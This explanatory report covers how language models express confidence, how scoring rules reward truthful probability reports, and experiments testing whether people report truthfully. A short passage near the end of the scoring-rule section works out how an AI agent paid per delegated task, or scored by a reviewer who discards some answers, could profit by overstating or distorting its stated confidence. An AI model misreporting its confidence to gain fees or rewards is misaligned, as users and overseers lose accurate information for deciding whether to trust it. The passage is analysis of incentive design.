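Being correct made less difference. Across all four datasets, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. When the researchers used the less familiar form of the right answer on trivia questions, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence. The models did give low confidence to obviously wrong answers, with an average of 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

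Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness in sampled answers. They measured how much confidence varied between answers with different meanings and between paraphrases. On average, the two amounts differed by about 0.06 for verbalized confidence, 0.18 for sequence likelihood and 0.23 for P(True). Verbalized confidence can therefore seem very stable partly because it hardly changes with the answer.

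When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The prompt did not say who had written either answer, so the model may simply have favored answers it already found likely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested authorship more directly by presenting the same multiple-choice answer either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply, then having the user ask for a confidence from 0% to 100%. Chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own.

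### Changing the request for confidence

Xia and colleagues also tried seven ways of asking for verbalized confidence. Some used a different scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100% or 0 to 10), and some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two offered thirteen phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", in either a plain or a lettered list. The standard deviation across these requests averaged 0.087, compared with 0.014 when the researchers changed only the instruction to answer.

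Some of that variation comes from translating the phrases into numbers. The researchers counted "almost certain" as 0.95, so a model that writes 100% on a numerical scale cannot express the same confidence with a phrase. Reports on different numerical scales agreed more closely with each other than with the phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones, especially with the lettered list.

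Dai and Wang studied the confidence scale in more detail in March 2026. They gave 3,136 questions to their six models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added an older model for some comparisons. They measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the confidence captured, from 0 for none to 1 for all. All seven models scored higher with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale. The score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale gave the worst results.

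Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the scores to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.58 for Gemini. The researchers converted each report to a position between the ends of the scale:

confidence = (report − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A report of 90 means 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100. The models' reports still clustered near the top of the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the reports were clearly outside the range.

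These results are weaker evidence about ranking than a change in AUROC would be. The measure depends on which reports exceed a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 after the conversion, so a change in the overall level of the reports can also affect it.

A prompt can also ask for the probability that the answer is wrong. If a model is consistent, this probability and its probability of being right should add up to 1. Meyer and colleagues included this request among the reworded prompts they tried in September 2026, using 99 trivia questions that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already answered. When subtracted from 1, the new numbers differed from the original confidence by an average of 0.043 for DeepSeek and 0.066 for Sonnet, compared with 0.084 and 0.053 for an ordinary paraphrase. Reversing the question therefore did not clearly change the reported confidence more than paraphrasing it did.

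The rankings also changed, but the small number of errors makes it hard to draw conclusions. The two new requests lowered Sonnet's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, while the paraphrase raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Sonnet made only eight errors, so moving a single wrong answer through the ranking can change its AUROC by up to 0.125. The researchers also did not repeat the original request, so some of Sonnet's variation may be sampling noise.

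The timing of the request had a larger effect on one of the models. When DeepSeek gave its confidence together with the answer, its ECE was 0.029. When it gave its confidence in the same answers in response to a second message, its ECE was 0.133, because its average confidence fell to 0.776 even though 91% of the answers were right. Sonnet's ECE rose only from 0.048 to 0.075.

### Is one kind of confidence better calibrated?

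In the most recent of these comparisons, from November 2026, Nikas and colleagues found verbalized confidence far less well calibrated than token probabilities. They tested seven open models with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters on questions from two multiple-choice datasets and from a set of 5,036 open questions.

Their scoring rule put verbalized confidence at a disadvantage. They counted any reply without both a valid answer and a valid confidence as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. If 90 out of 100 replies are perfectly calibrated and the other ten have the wrong format, those ten alone produce an ECE of 0.10. The rule is reasonable for software that needs a usable number every time, but it combines badly chosen probabilities with failures to follow the format.

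Even the better method could be poorly calibrated. On the open questions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 42.6% of the time, and its length-normalized likelihood had a calibration error of 0.543. The error would have been about 0.574 if the model had been fully confident in every answer.

These studies show that the level of confidence changes easily with the scale, the wording and timing of the request, and the text before a token score. The clearest evidence of a change in how answers rank by confidence comes from changing the instruction before a token score. The wording of a supplied answer can also change the ranking, because it raises confidence in some answers and not in others. Rewording the request for verbalized confidence may have the same effect, but the samples are too small to tell.

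Neither verbalized confidence nor token confidence can be said to be better calibrated in general. Which one is better can change with the prompt, even when the model and its answers stay the same. It also depends on how difficult the questions are, since higher confidence improves calibration when the model is usually right and worsens it when the model is usually wrong. AUROC avoids the problem of difficulty, but the comparison still depends on the prompt.

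Most of the evidence on token scores comes from small open models that gave short answers in English without reasoning first. The findings may not apply to current reasoning models, many of which do not provide the token probabilities needed to check. The evidence on verbalized confidence is more recent, since the tests of scale and wording included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

Kim and Kang conclude that there is no neutral baseline context for token scores and that the choice of context should depend on how people will use the score. If a program uses a model's confidence to decide whether to show its answer, the token score should come from the prompt that produced the answer. A cut-off chosen under one prompt may not work under another.

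They also list what researchers should report when they compare the two kinds of confidence:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer, and the full text before it when they read the token score
- the exact answer they scored, and its source if the model did not write it
- how they combined the token probabilities and decided which answers were right
- a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE, along with the method for estimating ECE
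- intervals for the gap between the two scores, with a winner named only where the intervals support one

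## When does a payment rule make the truth the best report?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment. If it pays more for some number other than the participant's belief, a participant who wants the money has a reason to report that number instead. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is the participant's best choice, given certain assumptions about what the participant wants.

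Suppose a participant believes with probability 0.8 that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics. Let p be this belief and q the probability the participant reports. The rule pays S(q, 1) if the answer is right and S(q, 0) if it is wrong, so the expected payment is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

Assume for now that the participant is risk neutral, which means caring only about this average.

### The linear rule and the quadratic rule

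An obvious idea is to pay the probability that the participant gave to whatever turned out to be true: q dollars if the answer is right and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong. The expected payment is then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

This is a straight line in q, so its highest point is always at one end. With a belief of 0.8, the line slopes upward, and a report of 1 earns 80 cents on average, while the truthful report earns 68. The best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below it.

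The quadratic rule pays 1 minus the Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and 1 − q² for a wrong one. As the report q rises, each further increase adds less to the payment for a right answer, at a rate of 2(1 − q), and takes more from the payment for a wrong one, at a rate of 2q. At a report of 0.8 these rates are 0.4 and 1.6. The participant expects the gain with probability 0.8 and the loss with probability 0.2, and both products are 0.32, so neither raising nor lowering the report would increase the expected payment. Under the linear rule both rates are always 1, so the expected gain from raising the report always exceeds the expected loss, and the participant does best by reporting 1.

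Multiplying out the expected payment shows that this works for every belief:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q = p. The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper. If the belief is 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 84 cents on average, while reporting 1 earns 80 cents.

Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, describe an equivalent procedure that may be easier to picture. The participant buys many small bets on the answer at a price that rises from zero, and says when to stop. A bet that pays $1 is worth 80 cents to someone with a belief of 0.8, so it makes sense to keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents. If the participant stops at a price of q, the total comes to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The total for a right answer equals the quadratic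 payment, and the total for a wrong answer is one dollar below it, whatever the report.

### The logarithmic rule and the general form

The logarithmic rule pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Setting the slope of the expected payment to zero gives

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

which again holds only at q = p. The initial training of language models uses this rule, since it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

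The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ in how they treat extreme reports. For a participant whose belief is 0.8, reporting 0.99 lowers the expected score 3.6 times as much as reporting 0.7 under the quadratic rule, and about 17 times as much under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule also gives a score of minus infinity to a participant who reports 0 for something that then happens. No participant can pay an infinite amount, so experimenters have to cut the scale off somewhere, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the rule is then no longer strictly proper.

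Both rules are cases of one construction. Take any function G that curves upward between 0 and 1 (a convex function), and pay

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′ is the slope of G. For a participant with belief p, the expected payment works out to

G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)

This is the height, at p, of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the participant can earn at most G(p) on average, and earns it by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns less on average. The quadratic rule comes from G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and the logarithmic rule from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

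The converse also holds. Under any scoring rule, the expected payment from a fixed report is a straight line in p. If the truth is always the best report, the expected payment from truthful reporting is the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex. Leonard Savage published this characterization in 1971, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces a version of it to McCarthy in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) made the characterization rigorous and extended it to forecasts of almost any quantity in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

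A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose it pays $1 whenever the report is on the correct side of 0.5. If a participant believes the probability is 0.8, the truth is a best report, but so are 0.51 and 1. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives this kind of incentive because it rewards picking the more likely option, regardless of how sure the participant is.

A proper rule stays proper if the experimenter multiplies all the payments by a positive number, or adds a fixed amount for right answers and a different fixed amount for wrong ones. Other changes that look harmless can make the rule improper. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score by comparing it with the score of a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

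### A small lie costs very little

Under the quadratic rule, misreporting a belief by d costs a participant, on average, d² times the maximum payment. If the maximum is $10, a participant who is off by 5 percentage points loses 2.5 cents, and one who is off by 10 points loses 10 cents. Participants who find it tiring to work out the exact number, or who have any small reason to report a different one, therefore lose almost nothing by misreporting.

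A cleverer formula doesn't help much. For a general rule, a small misreport costs about ½G″(p)d², where G″ is the curvature of G. In *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture notes updated in 2026, Healy gives a short argument that bounded payments limit this curvature. The slope of G at any point q equals S(q, 1) − S(q, 0). If all payments lie between 0 and 1, the slope must stay between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 across the scale. The quadratic rule has a curvature of exactly 2 everywhere, so any other rule with the same range of payments must have lower curvature at some beliefs, though it may have higher curvature at others. To make lying cost more at every belief, the experimenter has to widen the range of payments.

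### Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half

Many people would rather have a guaranteed $50 than a 50% chance of $100. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function that rises more and more slowly with money, such as the square root, and assume that people maximize expected utility.

With a belief of 0.8 and square-root utility, the participant chooses q to maximize

0.8 × √(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − q²)

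The maximum is at a report of about 0.74. The truthful report would pay 96 cents for a right answer and 36 cents for a wrong one, while reporting 0.74 would pay about 93 and 46 cents. This lowers the average payment by less than half a cent but raises the payment for a wrong answer by about ten cents. A report of 0.5 would pay 75 cents either way, so moving toward it works like buying insurance. The insurance is cheap because the average payment changes little near the truthful report.

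Such a participant is shading in the sense used here, though they don't wish to mislead anyone. An experimenter who knew that the participant's utility was the square root of the payment could undo the effect by paying the square of the quadratic score, because the participant's utility would then equal the score, but experimenters usually don't know the utility function. Schlag and colleagues report a proof that no rule with fixed money payments makes the truth the best report for every utility function.

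Shrinking the payments doesn't help in this example, although it is the oldest suggestion, made on the grounds that people should be close to risk neutral about pennies. Dividing every payment by 100 divides the participant's utility by 10 for every report, so 0.74 is still the best one. According to Schlag and colleagues, Armantier and Treich (2013) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that smaller payments reduce the bias only for people whose relative risk aversion rises with the amount at stake. For people whose relative risk aversion falls, smaller payments make the bias worse. Relative risk aversion measures caution about gaining or losing a given percentage, and it is constant for the square-root utility in this example.

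The experimenter can instead measure the distortion and correct for it. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, first ask about events with known odds, such as throws of dice. If a participant reports 0.74 for an event with a known chance of 0.8, a later report of 0.74 about something else counts as a belief of 0.8. The correction requires each report to correspond to one belief, so it fails when a participant reports 0.5 for a range of moderate beliefs. Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, explain this pattern by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

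### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule (BSR) removes the problem by changing what the score buys. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, offer a fixed prize and let the report determine only the chance of winning it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The participant reports q.
2. The experimenter finds out whether the answer is right.
3. A computer draws a number K at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
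4. The participant wins the prize if the squared error is below K. The squared error is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one.

Since K is uniform, it exceeds a squared error of 0.04 with probability 0.96. A report of 0.8 therefore wins with probability 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. These probabilities match the amounts of money paid under the quadratic rule.

The rule can use two random numbers instead of a comparison with a squared error, so the participant doesn't have to follow the algebra. The computer draws two independent uniform numbers. If the answer is right, the participant wins when at least one of them is below q. If the answer is wrong, the participant wins when at least one is above q. Both numbers exceed q with probability (1 − q)², so the chance of winning with a right answer is 1 − (1 − q)², as before. By the same reasoning, the chance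 with a wrong answer is 1 − q².

To see why risk attitude drops out, let W be the overall chance of winning. The participant's expected utility is

u(no prize) + W × [u(prize) − u(no prize)]

The bracket is a fixed positive number for anyone who wants the prize, however cautious or reckless they are. So the best report maximizes W, which equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². With square-root utility, the best report is now 0.8 instead of 0.74.

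*Eliciting Beliefs by Paying in Chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that the same step works for any proper score with an upper and a lower limit, since the score can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and used as the chance of winning. The untruncated logarithmic rule doesn't qualify because it has no lower limit.

A weaker assumption remains, which is that the participant must treat "a 96% chance if I'm right and a 36% chance if I'm wrong" as a single 84% chance, combining a personal belief with the known odds of a random draw. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction and proves that if every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule is incentive compatible for someone, that person must combine the chances this way.

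### Probability matching

Another mechanism needs less from the participant. It derives from a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964 to find out what an object is worth to someone. The person names a price, the experimenter draws a random price, and the person buys at the random price if it is below the one they named. The named price determines whether they buy but not how much they pay, so they have no reason to understate it. Schlag and colleagues credit Ducharme and Donnell (1973) with applying the method to probabilities, and list several later versions, including one that Edi Karni published in 2009.

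The participant reports q, and a computer draws r uniformly between 0 and 1. If r is at most q, the participant gets a bet that pays the prize if the answer is right. If r is above q, the participant gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability r.

A participant who believes the bet has a chance p of winning the prize does best to report p. Reporting q < p changes the outcome only when r falls between q and p. The participant then gets a lottery with chance r instead of the bet, which has the higher chance p. Reporting q > p changes the outcome only when r falls between p and q. The participant then gets the bet instead of the lottery, which has the higher chance r. For every other r, the false report and the true one have the same result, so lying never improves the participant's chance of winning and sometimes lowers it.

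In this argument, the participant compares one bet with one lottery at a time and doesn't have to average over anything. Healy presents the mechanism as a list of 100 rows, each offering a choice between the bet and a lottery. The lottery's chance of winning rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The participant chooses where to switch from the bet to the lottery, and the experimenter pays one row picked at random. The truth is the best report as long as the participant would never prefer a set of choices that is worse in some rows and better in none. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, also note that Karni's mechanism requires neither risk neutrality nor expected utility.

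The price is an even flatter incentive. The overall chance of winning is

pq + (1 − q²)/2 = ½(1 + p²) − ½(q − p)²

so misreporting by d costs d²/2, half as much as under the BSR with the same prize. Someone with a belief of 0.8 who reports 0.7 loses out only when r falls between the two numbers, which happens one time in ten, and then loses 5 percentage points on average. The overall chance of winning drops by half a percentage point.

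### When the participant has a stake in the outcome

So far, the scoring payment has been the participant's only stake in the answer. Suppose the participant has also bet on St. Louis and will collect an extra $1 if it is right. A risk-neutral participant would ignore the bet, because its expected payout is the same whatever they report. A risk-averse participant can hedge by reporting a lower probability for St. Louis, which increases the scoring payment if St. Louis is wrong and the bet pays nothing.

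The best reports at a belief of 0.8 with square-root utility are as follows, taking a maximum payment or prize of $1:

| Payment rule | No stake | Extra $1 if right | Extra $1 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, paid in money | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BSR or probability matching | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The mechanisms that pay in chances are truthful when there is no stake, but in this example the stake distorts them more than the quadratic rule. A participant who already has $1 from the bet gains 0.41 units of utility from winning the prize (√2 − √1), while one who has nothing gains a full unit. The prize is worth more when the answer is wrong, so the participant shifts chances of winning toward that case. If the prize is worth v₁ when the answer is right and v₀ when it is wrong, the best report is

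q = p × v₁ / (p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₀)

Unless p is 0 or 1, this equals p only if v₁ = v₀. Economists call that condition state-independence, meaning that the outcome itself doesn't change how much the participant values the payment.

Hedging is a practical worry in economics because participants in experiments often play a game and also predict the other player's move. One precaution that Schlag and colleagues list is to pay for only one of the two, chosen at random, so that participants can't use one payment to make up for the other. This works because the experimenter controls the stake. Hossain and Okui concede in their 2009 working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, that the BSR fails if participants have a private stake, and they cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can succeed without full knowledge of participants' utility.

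The stake need not be money. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who report very different chances that a candidate will win. They may really disagree, or they may be exaggerating in favor of their own side. Their choices among bets can't show which, because those choices depend only on p × v₁ and (1 − p) × v₀, where p is the chance they believe the candidate has of winning, and v₁ and v₀ are what the prize is worth to them if the candidate wins or loses. A report of 0.8 could come from a belief of 0.8 and a prize worth the same either way, a belief of 0.67 and a prize worth twice as much if the candidate wins, or a belief of 0.89 and a prize worth half as much if the candidate wins.

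Tsakas shows that one extra question can at least reveal the direction of the error. After the report, the experimenter offers a choice between two coin tosses. They involve the prize and an action known to make the event more likely, such as a donation to the candidate's campaign. In the first toss, the participant gets either both the prize and the donation or neither. In the second, the participant gets exactly one of them. If the donation raises the probability of winning by δ, the first toss is better by

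½ × δ × (v₁ − v₀)

Someone who picks the first toss must value the prize more if the candidate wins, and that is true exactly when their report is higher than their belief. Picking the second toss means the report is too low, and indifference means it is truthful. The test recovers the belief itself only if the participant is indifferent, and it requires an action whose effect on the event is beyond dispute.

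### What all of these rules assume

Every rule in this section requires an outcome that somebody will observe, an objective that the experimenter knows, and a report that affects only its own payment.

A strictly proper rule elicits an honest prediction of the grade the grader will record, even if the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects a tenth of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, someone who believes an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right should report 0.72, the chance that it will be marked right. The rule can't score a report if nobody will ever grade the answer.

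Reinforcement learning usually pushes a model in training toward outputs with a higher average reward. This is the risk-neutral case, so a trainer can use the quadratic rule directly, without prizes or lotteries. But the average is taken over the whole reward, so if the trainer also rewards right answers or pleasing a human rater, those rewards shape the report along with the scoring rule.

Schlag and colleagues explicitly assume that the outcome is independent of the report. If a reviewer discards every answer reported at 0 and records it as a failure, reporting 0 always earns the full payment of 1, while the truthful report of 0.8 earns 0.84 on average.

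The report may also influence what other people do. Suppose a user delegates a task only if the stated confidence is at least 0.8, and the agent collects a fee for each task. An agent with a belief of 0.7 lowers its expected quadratic score by 0.01 if it reports 0.8, so any fee above one hundredth of the maximum score makes the lie worthwhile. For an agent with a belief of 0.5, the fee must exceed 0.09. A benefit that grows steadily with the report also encourages overstatement, even without a threshold. If an agent with belief p gains b × q on top of its quadratic score for reporting q, its best report is p + b/2, up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.1, most reports are 5 percentage points too high, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

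## Do people report truthfully under such rules?

The binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, soon became the method that many economists preferred. The proof behind it assumes that participants want the highest overall chance of winning and can tell which report gives it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether real participants behave this way. They argue that a mechanism should also be behaviorally incentive compatible, which means that people do report truthfully under its incentives, and they propose two minimum conditions:

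- Participants report truthfully more often when they have information about the incentives than when they don't.
- When participants choose directly among the payoffs, with no mention of beliefs, most of them pick the one that is best in theory.

The binarized rule failed both.

### The two-urn experiment

Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, each holding five balls, with more red balls in the red urn. The computer selected one urn, and the screen showed the chance that it was the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then used a slider to report their own estimate of that chance. This is an induced belief, because the experimenters supply the probability and therefore know what the truthful report is. The students gave a new estimate after seeing one ball from the selected urn, and a third after seeing another. They played ten rounds,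 and each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

The experimenters told everyone that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. In the full-information version, they also explained the procedure in words. As a student moved the slider, the screen showed the chance of winning for each urn, and after every round it showed the chance the student had earned. These are some of the payoffs, with a last column that the students did not see:

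| Report for the red urn | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance when red has a probability of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For the first guess, students only had to repeat the probability on the screen, but 41.5% of these reports differed from it. Of the students, 85% made at least one such false report, and the rate of false reports did not fall over the ten rounds. The rate was 24.6% when the given probability was 50% and 52.8% otherwise. Most were not slips of the slider, since false reports were off by 16.7 percentage points on average. Ignoring errors of up to 5 points still left a rate of 40.6% for probabilities other than 50%.

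In a second version, the experimenters removed all the numbers about payoffs. They still told students about the prize and said that reporting truthfully gave them the best chance of winning it. They also offered to explain the details at the end, but only one student asked. The false-report rate fell to 21.7% overall and to 20.3% for probabilities other than 50%.

The table gives the false-report rates for these two versions and three others. The last two columns show the direction of false reports when the given probability was not 50%. A few other false reports were on the wrong side of 50%.

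| What students learned about the payoffs | All reports | Given 50% | Given another probability | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward the nearer end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full numerical information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Feedback after each round (rounds 9 and 10) | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
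| A description in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Only that the truth is best | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

In the full-information version, reports moved toward 50% more often than away from it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.058). The comparison between versions is stronger evidence that full information shifts reports toward 50%. Such moves were almost five times as frequent with full information as when students knew only that truthful reporting was best, while moves away from 50% did not increase significantly.

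### Confusion, hedging or flat incentives?

Some students may have misunderstood the task, or suspected a trick because the answer was on the screen. Both should happen about equally often whether or not students see the payoffs. Danz and colleagues therefore attribute 38% of the false reports in the full-information version (20.3 out of 52.8) to the task itself and the other 62% to the incentives.

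Economists used to attribute reports near 50% to risk aversion, which does pull reports toward the center under the quadratic rule. Under the binarized rule, risk aversion shouldn't matter. Consistent with this, Danz and colleagues measured students' risk attitudes by having them choose between sure payments and lotteries, and found that these attitudes did not predict how often students misreported or whether their reports moved toward 50%.

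A more likely cause is that students combined the two chances on the screen incorrectly. The correct calculation weights each chance by the probability of its urn. A student who averages them instead gets a 66% chance of winning for a report of 80% and a 75% chance for a report of 50%, so 50% looks better. To test this, the experimenters gave one group a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for any report once students entered their true belief. False reports fell by 13 percentage points when the given probability was not 50% (p = 0.056), and the pull toward the center disappeared. Danz and colleagues estimate from this that failure to combine the chances correctly accounts for about a quarter of the false reports. The calculator mainly helped students who did well on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer.

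That leaves about 37% for other features of the incentives. One possible explanation is hedging, which here means accepting a lower overall chance of winning to make that chance more even across the two urns. If the red urn has a probability of 80%, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Some students described this reasoning afterwards. One wrote that a report of 50% "would result in being paid the $8 75% of the time" whichever urn it was.

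A different formula would not remove the temptation. Suppose someone believes the more likely outcome has probability p. Healy shows that under any smooth, strictly proper rule, reporting a tiny bit closer to 50% raises the payoff if the less likely outcome happens by p/(1 − p) times as much as it lowers the payoff if the more likely one does. For a belief of 80% the ratio is 4, and for 99% it is 99. Anyone who compares the two payoffs without weighting them by their probabilities will find moving toward 50% attractive.

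The incentives were also very flat. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for only two of each student's 30 guesses, so the average cost per guess was about half a cent. But the incentives were equally flat in every version, so flatness alone cannot explain why showing the payoffs caused more false reports or why those reports moved toward 50%. It does explain why a weak motive or a small misunderstanding was enough to change a report. Students who saw the payoffs could also see how little a false report cost.

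To test their second condition without asking about beliefs, Danz and colleagues had 162 participants choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets with the same payoffs as the binarized rule. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, and participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of counting. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. With a 20% chance of red, 50.6% chose a pair with more even chances than the best one, and 19.8% chose a pair with less even chances. With a 30% chance, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%.

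These participants were not asked about their beliefs, so they cannot have misunderstood such a question. The result still doesn't distinguish hedging from poor arithmetic, because participants had no calculator and, unlike the students in the urn task, no hint about which choice was best.

In the version with gradual feedback, students started with only the statement that the truth was best, and after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. Danz and colleagues count this as further evidence of center bias, since misreporting ended up more common for probabilities other than 50%. But in the last two rounds, false reports moved toward the nearer end of the scale about three times as often as toward 50%. The feedback may be the reason, because it showed the chance of winning only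 for the urn that the computer had selected. That was usually the likelier urn, and when it was, a more extreme report would have earned a higher chance.

The payoff numbers clearly caused many of the false reports, and failure to combine the chances explains some of them. Hedging fits the full-information results and the students' comments, but the evidence for it is less direct. Hedging alone should also have moved reports toward 50% in the feedback version, and it did not.

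### Do the results hold up?

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the center bias. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it does not test whether other people would behave the same way.

A trial with new participants produced no useful result. In *Replication*, a study registered at the Technical University in Freiberg, Lehmann (2025) planned to ask 140 people at a conference about UK National Lottery outcomes, which have known odds. Half of them would see numerical information about the binarized rule. Only eight people took part, and the registry lists no paper or public data.

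Danz and colleagues ran their own comparison for the quadratic rule, with 60 online participants in each group. The false-report rate was 39.2% with information about the payoffs and 25.6% without it. Risk attitudes again did not predict who misreported, although risk aversion could explain misreporting in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reporting.

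The main evidence against this conclusion comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, which compared the binarized rule with a price list (the row-by-row form of probability matching) and with a version that did not show payoffs. Participants in all three conditions read the same statement about reporting truthfully. They answered some questions alone and others in pairs. The pairs discussed each answer in a chat window, so the researchers could see when a pair agreed on a belief and then reported something else.

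When 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported 60% under the binarized rule, compared with 91.7% under the price list and 92.1% without payoff information. For a coin toss, the rates were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%, in the same order. Judging by their chats, pairs departed from a belief they had stated in only 8 of 671 answers under the binarized rule, 3 of 671 under the price list and none without payoff information. Most errors on harder questions came from confusion.

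However, the two easy probability questions had answers of 60% and 50%, where a pull toward the center would have little or no effect. Danz and colleagues found a stronger pull farther from the center. Their estimates imply an average report of about 71% when the given probability is 80%, and 67% when it is 70%. The chats also leave out anything people didn't write down, and one pair reported 75% for the coin toss without exchanging any messages.

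Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, under which reporting 100% for the jar pays the most on average, but they did not tell participants this. Even so, 89.8% of individuals and all the pairs reported the true number, 60%. This suggests that people often give the true number when it is easy to find, whatever the payment rule encourages. If so, accurate answers to easy questions are weak evidence that a rule works. Incentives can also do little to improve reports on easy questions, though they can still make those reports worse.

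In an online follow-up with about 100 people in each of five groups, Healy and Kagel found that the results depended on the interface. Their participants typed a number instead of using a slider, and the pictures, instructions and payoff displays also differed from those in Pittsburgh. They suggest that the given probability may have been displayed too small on the original screen, which would have made the payment information more distracting. All the Pittsburgh versions used the slider, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but distraction could, in which case a better layout might solve part of the problem. Healy and Kagel call their follow-up a "robust replication" instead of an exact one, and warn against concluding that the original result does not replicate.

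### Beliefs that people form themselves

The second and third guesses in the urn task are closer to real studies, where researchers don't already know what people believe, because students had to work out how a red or blue ball changed the odds. Few did so exactly, so Danz and colleagues counted the reports that were more than 15 points from the correct probability. These made up 33% of reports with full information and 25% to 28% in most of the other versions. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, students reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases with full information, and in 2.9% when they knew only that telling the truth was best.

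To see whether such distortions matter for research, Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's (2007) well-known experiment on gender and competition. Participants had two minutes to solve as many addition problems as they could. They first earned 50 cents per correct answer, then competed in groups of four whose winner earned $2 per correct answer. For a third round, they chose between the two payment schemes. The original study found that men chose the tournament more often than women who had performed equally well, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the difference.

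The new version had 142 participants in the main analysis. At the end, they reported how likely they were to rank first, second, third or fourth in their group, with payment by the binarized rule. Some saw the numerical payoffs and some did not. The table compares women with men who performed equally well:

| | Without payoff numbers | With payoff numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Women's reported chance of ranking first, compared with men's | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
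| Gap in choosing the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| The same gap after also accounting for confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

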